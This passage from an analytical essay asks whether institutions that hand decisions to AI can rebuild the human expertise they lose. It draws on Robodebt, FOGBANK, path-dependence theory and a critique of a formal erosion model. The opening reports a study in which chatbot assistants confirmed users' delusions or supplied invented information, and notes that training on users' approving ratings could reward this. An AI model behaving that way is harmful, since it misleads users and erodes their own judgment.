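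Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were less common, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000. These figures measure the potential for harm. Clear signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that someone had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Both are probably underestimates, because people seldom return to tell a chatbot that they regret following its advice. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 severe cases of the most common kind every day.

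About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. In some conversations, people asked for the exact wording of messages to a romantic partner and appeared to send them unchanged.

Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, though the researchers don't know why. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Training an assistant on such ratings could therefore unintentionally encourage people to defer to it. But letting an assistant script a text message is far less serious than a society losing the ability to govern itself. The study covers one company's consumer product and doesn't examine how ministries or firms use AI.

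### Robodebt, where people took the decision back

Australia's Robodebt scheme suggests that people can regain authority they have lost to automated systems. The government had long compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their tax records. When the figures disagreed, an official investigated and might ask the employer for pay records. From 2015 the government automated much of this work to save money, and cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

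The software divided a person's annual income evenly across the year, a calculation that involved no AI. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even while she was claiming benefits, so the system sends her a bill. She then has to prove the bill wrong, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

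The government raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so the question did not reach a court and the scheme continued. In November 2019, facing a test case in the Federal Court, the government conceded that debts based only on averaging were unlawful and stopped raising them. It later repaid about A$750 million. A royal commission, a powerful public inquiry, heard evidence linking the scheme to suicides and reported in 2023 that it was "neither fair nor legal".

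Removing human checks did great harm, and the institution resisted correction for years until courts and public pressure stopped it. In a similar scandal over welfare benefits in the Netherlands, automated checks led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and helped bring down the government in 2021, according to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*.

Both schemes were unusually easy to challenge because everyone who received a false demand knew about it, and the law gave courts a definite standard to check it against. When software wrongly rates a cannery as safe, nobody receives a notice. Stopping Robodebt also meant giving up an unlawful calculation, which takes much less time than training a new generation of inspectors. The case is therefore strong evidence that a society can recover authority over an automated decision, but weaker evidence that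 it would recover lost preventive skill.

### Whether losing the skill matters

People often lose skills without much harm. *Who's in Charge?* argues, for example, that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no less empowered. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every component, as long as they can challenge decisions and revise the arrangements.

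Insisting on human skill can also lead to avoidable deaths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. A health service that rejected it to keep its radiologists in practice would miss cancers now to guard against a failure that may never happen.

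This reply is convincing as long as someone can tell whether the system works and can replace it if it doesn't. In the Swedish trial, researchers could check the results without relying on a radiologist's judgment or the software's, by counting the cancers that appeared between screenings. There were slightly fewer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). GPS users also find out quickly when the system is wrong, because they arrive at the wrong place. But an inspectorate guarding against a contaminant that turns up once in fifteen years gets very little such feedback.

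A human reviewer won't necessarily catch an AI system's mistakes. Sánchez cites studies in which wrong suggestions from an AI sharply reduced doctors' accuracy and misled even those with training in AI. In another trial, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with the help of GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. These doctors apparently gained little from a system that outperformed them. A reviewer who can neither catch the system's mistakes nor benefit from its strengths adds little to the process except someone for the public to blame.

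Replacing the system is also difficult. Another supplier's software may miss the same contaminant, especially if it uses the same logs. Some firms have rehired people after replacing them with AI, but that depends on the people still being available. Contractor and Reyes's results suggest that AI might make retraining quicker, but someone still has to know what the trainees should learn.

An inspectorate probably doesn't need 200 skilled inspectors to be able to return to human inspection later. Ten who visited randomly chosen plants without seeing the software's scores could find many of its mistakes and train others if necessary. They could not take over the whole country's inspections in an emergency, and they might need years to find a rare fault. But they would cost far less than the old workforce, so the reply is right that most of the skill can go. In a good year, however, those ten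 inspectors would find nothing the software had missed, and a director looking for savings could easily conclude that they were unnecessary.

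## When institutional change is hard to reverse

The third premise is that once cuts pass some threshold, as when a director has cut even the last ten inspectors who visited plants at random, rebuilding costs more than any institution would gain from it. This draws on research on *path dependence*, in which the present outcome depends on the order of past events as well as present conditions.

### Typewriters, technologies and urns

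Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) made the typewriter keyboard economic historians' standard example of lock-in. Christopher Sholes rearranged his typewriter's keys so that the typebars would jam less often, and Remington finished the QWERTY layout in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs without typebars could use more sensible layouts. But when touch typing arrived late in that decade, its teachers used Remington's keyboard. Firms then wanted machines that typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the keyboard that most firms had. Manufacturers could change their layouts cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so by 1905 the main makers of rival machines were offering QWERTY too.

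David reports US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the later Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Ordinary employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because typists could take the skill to another employer. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute that QWERTY beat a better keyboard. But QWERTY could be path dependent without being inferior, and Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong support for the view that specific historical circumstances shaped its development.

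Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled the general case, in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all buyers prefer technology A by $2 and half prefer B by $2. Buyers arrive in random order, and each sale of a technology adds 10 cents to its value for later buyers. Once A is more than 20 sales ahead, every later buyer chooses A, including those who would otherwise prefer B. Chance will eventually give one technology such a lead, on average after about 440 sales.

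Each buyer in this example chooses sensibly, and the cost of changing the outcome keeps growing. When A is 21 sales ahead, a subsidy of just over 10 cents would win back the people who prefer B. When A is 200 sales ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed $18.

Path dependence doesn't always eliminate the alternative, though, as an urn of coloured balls shows. The urn starts with one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Drawing red first raises the chance of red from 50% to 67%, while a single draw barely changes the odds once the urn holds many balls. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it can settle at any level. When the urn holds 100 balls, it is as likely to contain 10 red ones as 50.

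Suppose that the leading colour attracts more than its share of new balls. For example, let the chance of drawing each colour be proportional to the square of its number of balls. With 60 red balls and 40 black, the chance of red is 69%, so the red share tends to rise, which raises the chance of red again. One colour ends up with nearly all the balls. David cites a proof of this by Arthur and colleagues for a broad class of urns.

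An inspectorate that settled at 63% software and 37% human visits would still have working inspectors. The third premise requires something closer to the urn that favours the leader, where each step towards software makes the next more attractive until hardly any human inspection remains. This seems plausible if inspectors lose skill as they make fewer visits, but an urn model cannot establish that inspectorates behave this way.

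### What Page separates

In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) complains that people use "path dependence" for almost any case in which history matters. He separates four causes that are easy to confuse. The examples here are invented.

| Term | Page's meaning | Example in the inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns | The more often people make a choice, the greater its benefits | The software's scores improve as more plants send it data |
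| Self-reinforcement | A choice brings about forces or institutions that help sustain it | The ministry closes the inspectors' training school |
| Positive feedback | People who make a choice benefit others who make the same one | A neighbouring country buys the software and shares its alerts |
| Lock-in | A choice becomes better than any other because enough people have already made it | Courts, insurers and plants all rely on the scores, so dropping them would disrupt everyone |

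Of these examples, only closing the school directly destroys preventive capacity. The others make the software more useful, which could improve food safety.

Page also shows that increasing returns don't guarantee that history matters in the long run. A century ago, petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper and more convenient as more people bought them. Petrol gained much more from this, partly because it was easy to carry to farms, so Page thinks it would win almost every time if history were rerun. Software might similarly displace inspectors simply because it is better, in which case there would be less to regret.

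Page argues that path dependence comes mainly from choices that make other choices less valuable. In one example, five people consider buying two kinds of typewriter. If each purchase only makes that kind more valuable to others, all five eventually own both, whatever the order of purchases. But if each purchase makes the *other* kind less valuable, the order affects who ends up owning what. By the same reasoning, better software needn't eliminate human inspection. The greater danger is a fixed budget in which every payment for software removes an inspector's job. Separate funding could weaken that conflict, much as the separate firefighting fund did at the Forest Service.

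Page points out that the simple urn isn't strictly path dependent, because its contents depend on how many times each colour came up and not on the order. Order does matter for expertise, because an office that hires ten recruits after its old staff retire has nobody to teach them, whereas training the same recruits earlier would have preserved the old staff's skill.

Page also relies on a mathematical result, the Ergodic Theorem, which makes permanent lock-in harder to establish. It applies to a system that has a limited number of possible conditions, can get from any condition to any other, and has fixed odds of moving between them. In the long run, the share of time such a system spends in each condition doesn't depend on where it started. But the system can still spend most of its time in a bad condition. If a capable office has a 10% chance each year of losing its expertise, and an office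 without expertise has a 1% chance of regaining it, the office will spend about 91% of the long run without it. Each loss will last a century on average, so it may seem permanent to the people who live through it, even though it isn't.

### Why politics makes reversal harder

Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that protections against lock-in are much weaker in politics than in markets. In a market, a firm with a poor product can lose its customers to a rival, and an investor who expects a new technology to win can fund its early losses in return for a share of later profits. But someone who distrusts her country's food inspectorate can't switch to another one. She can campaign to change it, but her effort may achieve nothing unless many others join in, and they would benefit from her success even if they stayed at home.

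Institutional change is harder to reverse when the people who hold power can write rules that help them keep it. They also deliberately make some institutions hard to change so that their opponents can't easily undo their work. Politics is also more confusing than most markets. A firm can learn fairly quickly from its sales that a product has failed, but a ministry has no equally clear measure, and many years may separate a decision from its results.

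Politicians' short time horizons are probably the most important of Pierson's reasons here. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to address the long-term finances of Social Security, the US public pension system. Stockman said he had little interest in spending political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010.

The new director in the food-inspection example had the same reason to renew the software contract. Suppose rebuilding human inspection costs $20 million a year for eight years, and then prevents $30 million of harm every year. If money a year from now is worth 3% less than money today, the costs are worth about $140 million today and the benefits about $790 million. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the usual test, which is whether the present value of the gain exceeds the cost of switching. Rebuilding easily passes this test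 for the country, but a director who serves five years would spend $100 million and prevent no harm before she left. The threshold in the third premise therefore depends heavily on whose gains count.

Pierson mostly argues from general features of politics, and his evidence on persistence is mixed. He cites Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled a large share of the population. Of 40 founded before 1900, ten were still that large a century or more later, while the other 30 had shrunk or disappeared. Pierson rejects the idea that institutions freeze permanently. He expects "bounded change", in which past commitments narrow the options until something weakens whatever sustains those commitments.

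### What would hold a replacement in place

Expertise is hard to restore because much of it is *tacit*, meaning that the people who have it can't fully write it down. Suppose one skilled inspector can train one recruit in two years, and nobody retires in the meantime. The number of inspectors then doubles every two years, so an office with ten can reach 200 in ten years, and an office with one can do so in sixteen. An office with none can't start this way, and has to find teachers abroad, bring people out of retirement or rediscover the skill by experiment. Losing the last inspector therefore sets back recovery far more than losing the other nine, even though it saves only one salary.

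Past investments can favor keeping the software even if the office follows economists' advice to ignore *sunk costs*, meaning money already spent that nobody can recover. Pierson notes that past investments can keep producing benefits, while an alternative may need a large new investment before it produces any. Software and human inspection might have cost the same when the office first chose between them. Ten years later, the software needs only a renewal fee, while human inspection needs recruits, teachers and several years of salaries before it works. This advantage shrinks whenever the software needs replacing, so the end of a contract is a good time to reconsider.

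People also adapt to the replacement. Analysts build careers on interpreting the scores, plant owners buy sensors to feed them, and the supplier hires staff to maintain them. All of these people know they would lose something if the office went back to sending human inspectors, while the people whom better inspection would save from a future outbreak don't know they would benefit.

Standards can outlast any particular supplier. If the law defines a safe plant by its score, an inspector who notices that something smells wrong has nowhere to record it. EH.net's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, where a gauge is more useful to a railway if connecting lines also use it. The work of departing from a standard can also recur. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) describes someone who gave up on using a Dvorak keyboard because he would have had to load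 drivers onto each Windows computer he used. Similarly, an inspectorate that rebuilt its skills but kept its old reporting rules would have to translate its findings to fit those rules every year.

Standards may be the easiest of these obstacles for a government to remove, though a single office can do little about them. Pierson cites Britain's switch to metric units, which the state could coordinate better than any market. He adds that this was a modest case, since switching was fairly cheap and the main difficulty was getting everyone to switch at once. A law can change a reporting format on a fixed date, but people would still need years to gain experience they lack.

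### How often institutions get stuck

There is also good reason to doubt that institutions get stuck very often. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen report that important strands of research on path dependence suggest strict lock-in is rare, and that institutions may normally change in small steps. Their opening example is Britain's House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish. The House survived, but successive governments greatly changed it by reducing its powers, adding members appointed for life and removing most of those who had inherited their seats.

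Mahoney and Thelen describe four kinds of gradual change. In *displacement*, people replace old rules with new ones. In *layering*, they add new rules alongside the old. In *drift*, the rules stay the same, but their effects change because circumstances have changed and nobody has updated the rules. In *conversion*, people use existing rules for a new purpose.

The food inspectorate's decline fits this scheme well. The office added software alongside its visits, which is layering, and it lost its skills while its statute stayed in place, which is close to drift. Gradual change can therefore destroy preventive capacity. A reformer could also use layering to restore it, by adding a small team of human inspectors without cancelling the software. That would face less resistance than a full reversal, since the supplier would keep its contract.

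Conversion could also help. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 created a deliberately weak agency to deal with discrimination at work. Its officials and civil rights groups then brought cases to court, and broad rulings turned the law into one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes. Inspectors might similarly persuade a court that an old duty to "inspect" requires a human to visit.

Mahoney and Thelen also argue that institutions need continuing political support to stay as they are. On this view, the software supplier and its allies have to keep winning arguments over budgets and rules to preserve the status quo. An election, a scandal or a split between them could give reformers a chance.

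This is a strong objection to the idea that institutions persist by themselves, but Mahoney and Thelen mainly study rules and how people interpret them. A court can reinterpret a statute in a day, but an inspectorate that has lost the last person who could teach its skills can't recover them that way. Mahoney and Thelen's evidence therefore does more to weaken the claim that authority gets locked in than the claim that lost expertise is hard to recover.

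### FOGBANK, a material the United States had to relearn to make

"Irreversible" can describe three different situations. Recovery may be *slow*, because training takes years however much money an office has. It may be *not worthwhile*, because it would take more than anyone with the power to order it stands to gain. Or it may be *impossible*, because no amount of time and money would bring the capacity back. The third premise requires only the second of these.

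In the early 1990s the US government decided to stop making FOGBANK, a nuclear-weapon material whose composition and purpose are secret, and to dismantle the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, started a programme to extend the life of the W76 submarine-launched warhead and needed FOGBANK again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost everyone who knew how had retired or left.

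NNSA recognised this as one of the programme's highest risks and sensibly planned to build a new plant early enough to solve any problems, test the process in an existing pilot plant in the meantime, and consider developing an alternative material. But the new plant started about a year late, and the agency didn't use the pilot plant as planned. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. Meanwhile, the Navy had to replace ageing parts in its old warheads, according to a GAO report quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*.

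GAO put the cost of the production problems at $69 million, about 3% of the roughly $2.1 billion that NNSA estimated it had spent on extending the life of its weapons from 2003 to 2008. The $69 million was only the overrun, so restoring production cost more than that in total. NNSA began making FOGBANK successfully in spring 2008, about eight years after it identified the risk. NNSA itself described the new material as "as good as, if not better than" the original (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK*, 2009).

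NNSA denied that it had ever lost the recipe but admitted that retirements had made its task harder. A 2009 Los Alamos National Laboratory article helps explain how NNSA and GAO could both be partly right. The modern process removed an impurity from one of the ingredients, but the material turned out to need it. Better records might not have been enough, because the original workers didn't know the impurity mattered and so wouldn't have known to record it.

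Lost knowledge was only one cause of the delay. GAO found that the plant's construction schedule was unrealistic and that the W76 programme manager had no authority over it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reads GAO's findings as evidence that poor planning and management mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. With better management, relearning might have been quicker and cheaper.

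FOGBANK is good evidence that lost expertise can be recovered. The United States restored a difficult process after closing the plant and losing most of the people who had run it. NNSA also developed an alternative material in case the original failed, which suggests that an inspectorate doesn't have to recover its old methods if it can find another way to catch what the software misses. The third premise therefore depends on how hard it would be to restore adequate prevention by the easiest route.

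But this was also a favourable case. NNSA had to relearn only one process for one material, could check the result against design requirements, and had many laboratory scientists who could investigate what had gone wrong. Los Alamos still funds the preservation of such knowledge, including through a research centre and new ways of teaching weapons work (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026), while few food inspectorates have anything comparable.

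Most importantly, NNSA had a customer, the Navy, which expected a specific number of working warheads by specific dates and knew at once when they were late. This made the loss visible and gave the agency a strong reason to fix it within a few years. An inspectorate that can no longer recognise a dangerous cannery still delivers its annual report on time, and because nobody is waiting for anything else from it, the loss can go unnoticed.

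## A formal model of irreversible capacity loss, examined

NNSA relearned how to make FOGBANK, so the third premise needs a reason why other institutions wouldn't recover what they had lost. Sahoo offers one through a mathematical model in which human capacity falls past a point of no return within about twenty years.

### The equation and its results

The model follows one quantity, *C*, which is the ability of an institution's people to challenge and change what AI systems recommend. Each year's capacity depends on the previous year's:

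*C*(*t*+1) = *C*(*t*) × (1 − δ*D*(*t*) − α if the capacity is unused)

*D* is delegation, measured as the share of decisions about resources that the institution makes without human deliberation. The erosion rate, δ, is the share of capacity that a year of full delegation destroys, which Sahoo sets at 8%. The atrophy rate, α, is a further 9% loss in any year when people don't use the capacity they have. A second equation makes delegation rise when capacity falls, which lowers capacity further. Delegation also rises when information systems amplify alarming events.

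An inspectorate that delegated everything and never used its own judgment would lose 17% of its remaining capacity each year. It would keep 39% after five years, 16% after ten and 6% after fifteen. If it started with 200 skilled inspectors, it would have the equivalent of 12 after fifteen years.

Sahoo reports that capacity crosses the threshold for recovery after 15 to 20 years at these rates. This takes 40 to 50 years at the slowest rates tested (3% and 2%) and 8 to 12 at the fastest (15% for both). Ordinary safeguards, such as formal channels for challenging an AI system's decisions, delay the crossing but don't prevent it. With safeguards, capacity crosses the threshold after 25 to 35 years according to the paper's main text, but after about 25 according to a chart.

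### Why capacity never recovers in the model

The expression in brackets is never greater than 1, so capacity can't rise. In this model, an inspectorate that delegated all its decisions for one year and then took them all back would stay at 92% of its former capacity forever, however many people it trained, and the recovery of FOGBANK would be impossible.

Sahoo therefore assumes irreversibility rather than deriving it. The paper argues verbally that rebuilding capacity would lose the competition for money. This may be right, but the equations have no terms for money, hiring or training, so they can't test it.

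The missing term also explains why safeguards only delay the loss of capacity. If a safeguard halves the yearly loss, capacity takes about twice as long to fall to any given level, but it still gets there. The same is true of any reform that leaves some lasting delegation, including those Sahoo recommends. Yet the paper's chart shows capacity recovering under the full set of reforms, which the equation can't produce. Another chart shows a 68% "welfare divergence" by 2050 caused by values fixed in 2026, although neither equation has a variable for values or welfare.

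Capacity falls below a threshold at every rate tested, which Sahoo treats as a sign of robustness. But any lasting loss, however small, would eventually take capacity below any threshold above zero.

The paper also describes the model as *bistable*, meaning that it has two stable outcomes, but this doesn't follow from the equations. In the paper's account, an institution that starts with high capacity would limit delegation, while one that starts with low capacity would lose what capacity it has. But if delegation settles at even 10%, capacity falls by at least 0.8% a year and approaches zero from any starting point. Sahoo could avoid this by specifying that delegation stops completely when capacity is high enough, but the paper gives no formula for delegation. Even then, capacity would not recover after a bad year, so enough bad years would still push it into decline.

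The paper also gives no value for the threshold, which makes the results hard to reproduce. One guess that fits all three reported ranges is a quarter of the starting capacity, with full delegation from the first year and no loss from disuse. Capacity then crosses the threshold in year 17 at the baseline rate, year 46 at the slowest and year 9 at the fastest. If the office also loses capacity to disuse every year, no single threshold fits all three ranges. Including both losses may double-count, since delegation erodes skill largely by leaving it unused.

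### The evidence behind the numbers

The paper's main empirical evidence is a drop in inflation-adjusted US federal spending on prevention, from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo describes this as a fall from about 86% of total federal spending to about 52%. But $150 billion is 86% of only $174 billion, and the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007.

The percentages make more sense as prevention's share of prevention and crisis spending combined. Crisis spending would then have risen from about $24 billion to $85 billion while the combined total barely changed. Readers can't check this shift because the paper names only broad categories, such as "preparedness investments" and "stimulus packages", and not the programmes in them. Like the English councils' spending figures, the series doesn't measure how much expertise agencies lost.

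The sources cited for the two rates of loss are a bigger problem. Sahoo cites Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) for the finding that people's ability to correct AI decisions falls by 10–15% a month when they rely on AI. But their paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, studied an online game in which workers decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and could choose to get the right answer for no gain or loss. The only skill to learn was when to distrust Marvin. Workers mostly got better at this with practice, though they barely improved when Marvin's errors followed no clean pattern. Bansal and colleagues did not measure any monthly loss of skill.

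For the loss from disuse, Sahoo cites Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown (2009), *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, for the claim that complex skills degrade by 10–20% a month without practice. But they write about short-term memory, such as holding a list of words in mind for a few seconds, and argue almost the opposite, that the passage of time is not the main reason people forget.

Two sources for the erosion rate are no better. Sahoo cites Leggett's *Feeding the Beast* as showing that institutions lose 10–15% of their capability when someone leaves an important role, but Leggett's subject is whether corporate capitalism is already a superintelligence that threatens humanity. Sahoo also cites *Organizational Learning*, a 2011 paper by Argote and Miron-Spektor, for a 5–15% loss of knowledge when manufacturers outsource work. That paper offers a theoretical framework for how organisations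 learn, so such a figure would have to come from another study.

Even if the sources had reported these rates, the conversion to yearly figures would be wrong. A loss of 10–20% a month compounds to 72–93% a year, but Sahoo converts it to 8–12%.

The 8% and 9% are therefore guesses, though not necessarily bad ones. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) used studies of particular skills to estimate rates of forgetting of 2% a week for doctors finding growths in colonoscopies and 0.2% a month for airline pilots. Over a year of full reliance, the doctors would lose about 65% of their skill and the pilots about 2%. Both estimates are rough, because Park, Kim and Han attribute the whole decline in the Polish colonoscopy study to AI and treat 38% of pilots failing a test as a 38% loss of skill. But if the rates for different skills vary even a tenth as much as this, a single rate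 for a whole government is not very informative.

### A model with a real threshold

The simplest repair is to add training. The version below is an original illustration and appears in none of these papers. Capacity runs from 0, when nobody can do the work, to 1, when the institution has all the expertise it could use:

d*C*/d*t* = *C* × [*rC*(1 − *C*) − *m*]

The left side is the change in capacity per year. The loss rate, *m*, covers retirement, disuse and delegation, while *r* measures how well training works. The term *rC*(1 − *C*) is the new capacity that each unit of existing capacity creates in a year. It is small when *C* is near 1, because there is little left to teach, and when *C* is near 0, on the assumption that isolated experts train people badly. A lone inspector has little time to teach, may know canneries but not dairies, and has no colleague to catch her bad habits.

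With *r* = 1 and *m* = 0.17, which is close to Sahoo's combined rate of loss, training and losses balance when an office's capacity is 0.22 or 0.78. Between these points, training outpaces losses, so capacity rises towards 0.78. Losses are larger above 0.78, and capacity falls back towards that level. They are also larger below 0.22, where capacity falls towards zero.

| Yearly rate of loss (*m*) | Capacity collapses if it starts below | Otherwise it settles at |
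|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Above 0.25 | Any level | Never settles |

Collapse is certain when the loss rate is above 0.25, because *C*(1 − *C*) can't exceed 0.25 and training never keeps up. Lowering the loss rate afterwards may not help. Suppose an office has a steady capacity of 0.78 at a loss rate of 0.17, then buys software that raises the rate to 0.30. After fifteen years its capacity is 0.29. If a new director then gets the loss rate back to 0.17, capacity recovers to 0.70 in about fourteen more years. If she does this after twenty years instead, capacity is already 0.15 and keeps falling, even at the original loss rate. She would have to get the rate below 0.13 for capacity to recover, and lower still if she waited longer.

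This is a threshold in the sense that the third premise needs, and it follows from the equation. But it depends entirely on the assumption that experts teach less well when they are scarce. If a lone expert can train people as fast as one with many colleagues, total rebuilding is *rC*(1 − *C*) and the equation becomes:

d*C*/d*t* = *rC*(1 − *C*) − *mC*

Capacity then returns to 1 − *m*/*r*, or 0.83 with the original numbers, from any level above zero. If *m* rises above *r*, capacity still collapses, but lowering *m* below *r* again reverses the decline as long as some expertise remains. The earlier example of ten inspectors becoming 200 in ten years relied on this more optimistic assumption. The capability-trap example had a different kind of threshold, which came from a fixed workload and disappeared when someone reduced that workload.

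### Traps that come from incentives

Two stable outcomes can also arise without poor teaching. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner whose skill grows with practice and decays with delegation. If she delegates a fixed share of tasks, her skill settles at the same level wherever it starts. If she instead delegates more whenever AI outperforms her, she ends up either fully skilled or fully reliant.

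In the paper's standard example, a learner who is as good as the AI becomes fully skilled if she starts by delegating less than a third of her tasks, and loses her skill if she starts by delegating more. Better AI makes this loss more likely, because less initial reliance is enough to cause it. The model is close to the feedback Sahoo describes, but includes the learning term that Sahoo leaves out. Sahoo's claim that there are two stable outcomes could therefore be right, even though the published equations don't support it.

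In Huang and Vishnoi's model, capping the learner's delegation would return her skill to a single level, however far it had fallen, but in the model with poor teaching, the same cap could fail to restore her skill if it had already fallen too far.

Incentives can also trap a population in reliance on AI even when each person is able to relearn the lost skill. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models workers who tend to copy more successful peers. If everyone is an expert, AI spreads only when work done with it is worth more than an expert's unaided work. Once everyone relies on AI, people return to working without it only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 32% of an expert's unaided work. Someone who gives up AI does poor work at first, so few people copy her, and she may well switch back before her skill returns.

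Doubling the speed of relearning raises the point of return from 0.32 to 0.49, so people go back sooner. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect this point, though faster forgetting makes it easier for a population to tip into reliance. Sahoo estimates two rates of forgetting but not the rate of relearning, which determines whether a return is possible in Lambiotte's model.

A temporary advantage can cause this kind of lock-in. In a version of the model where people occasionally switch at random, Lambiotte temporarily doubled the value of AI from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might. Assuming people reconsider their choice about once a week, roughly sixteen weeks at the higher value left the population reliant on AI even after the value returned to 0.6.

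Other pressures can remove the trap. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for unoriginality, since AI-assisted work is worth less when everybody's looks alike. The model has two stable outcomes only if the loss of skill outweighs this penalty. The penalty probably matters more to novelists than to food inspectors, because a cannery's risk score is just as useful when a dairy has one too. The model also implies that lock-in is weaker when people keep a decent minimum of skill however much they use AI.

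Park and colleagues draw a much bleaker conclusion. In their model, learning requires existing capability, and they argue that a society that delegated to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. They add that even removing the AI completely would not restore what people had lost. But their equation includes a small allowance for learning from scratch, so capability grows from any level once people stop delegating. When they cut that allowance to a twenty-fifth of its original value, recovery took only 2.8 times as long. Recovery can be slow in their model, but the collapse is permanent only if people keep delegating.

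Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not their threshold or the two stable outcomes. In their largest test, the model closely fits 102 national average scores in school mathematics from 15 countries. The test uses internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation and takes it as given, so it leaves out the equation that produces the two stable outcomes by making delegation respond to skill.

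Models of shared knowledge have a similar gap. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue that AI agents could cause "knowledge collapse", in which people stop contributing to society's shared knowledge. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), an appraisal of their model, points out that the collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when AI can answer for them, which nobody has measured.

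### How to tell the models apart

Sahoo suggests several warning signs, including how long experts stay in prevention jobs and how often officials challenge AI recommendations. These could reveal a decline but not which model is right, because every model here predicts a decline while losses are high. Their predictions differ on what happens when someone tries to rebuild. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue about civilizational collapse, an empirical test would have to identify the functions that matter, measure how much of them is gone and specify what would count as restoring them. For an inspectorate, this could mean hiding known hazards in a sample of plants and recording how many the inspectors find without software.

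Tracking total capacity after a budget increase would be a slow test. In the repaired model, the office that acts after fifteen years gains about 0.01 in its first year of recovery, while the one that acts after twenty loses about 0.006. No plausible inspection test could detect that difference in a year or two.

It would be quicker to count how many competent recruits each remaining expert trains per year in offices that have lost different shares of their staff. If experts teach less well when few remain, this number should be lower in the most depleted offices. In that case, with *r* = 1, a unit of capacity creates 0.09 new units a year when *C* is 0.1, and 0.25 when *C* is 0.5. If experts teach equally well however few remain, the figures are 0.9 and 0.5, so each expert should train the most recruits in the most depleted offices. Researchers would need to compare offices with similar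 budgets and recruits, because a badly depleted office may also struggle to attract good trainees.

A test for an incentive trap would instead compare offices that must do a fixed share of inspections without software with offices that can choose. If there is a trap, skill should return in the first group even where it had fallen very low. Researchers would also need to record who holds the remaining skill. In one of Lambiotte's simulations, skill among people who still worked without AI contributed about three times as much to a population's recovery as the same amount of skill among AI users. Two inspectorates with the same average skill could therefore have very different chances of recovering.

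FOGBANK fits the more optimistic model, but NNSA could draw on the weapons laboratories, so its capacity was never close to zero. Public health laboratories that have lost most of their specialists and have no larger institution to draw on would be a harder test of that model.

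## Whether competition rewards rebuilding lost capacity

The fourth premise is that no outside pressure, whether from competition, elections or law, reverses the loss of capacity. An institution with no reason of its own to rebuild may still have to if a rival starts to outperform it. For private firms, competition is an obvious source of such pressure, and it has sometimes led them to recover lost capacity.

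### Why markets should correct the mistake

The optimistic case doesn't require managers to understand what they have lost. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving, although none of them knew where the petrol was. Similarly, profitable firms survive, whatever their reasons for acting as they did, and other firms copy what the survivors seem to have in common.

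Suppose some food companies keep their experienced quality inspectors out of habit, while others replace theirs with software. If the inspectors save more than they cost, the companies that kept them will tend to grow, and the others will shrink or start hiring inspectors again. This could happen even if nobody realized the inspectors were the reason.

People who see the mistake can make money by correcting it. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence by how much harm an early choice does and whether anyone could have avoided it. The examples here are invented.

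| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice is costly to leave but does no harm | A company picks one of two equally good inspection systems |
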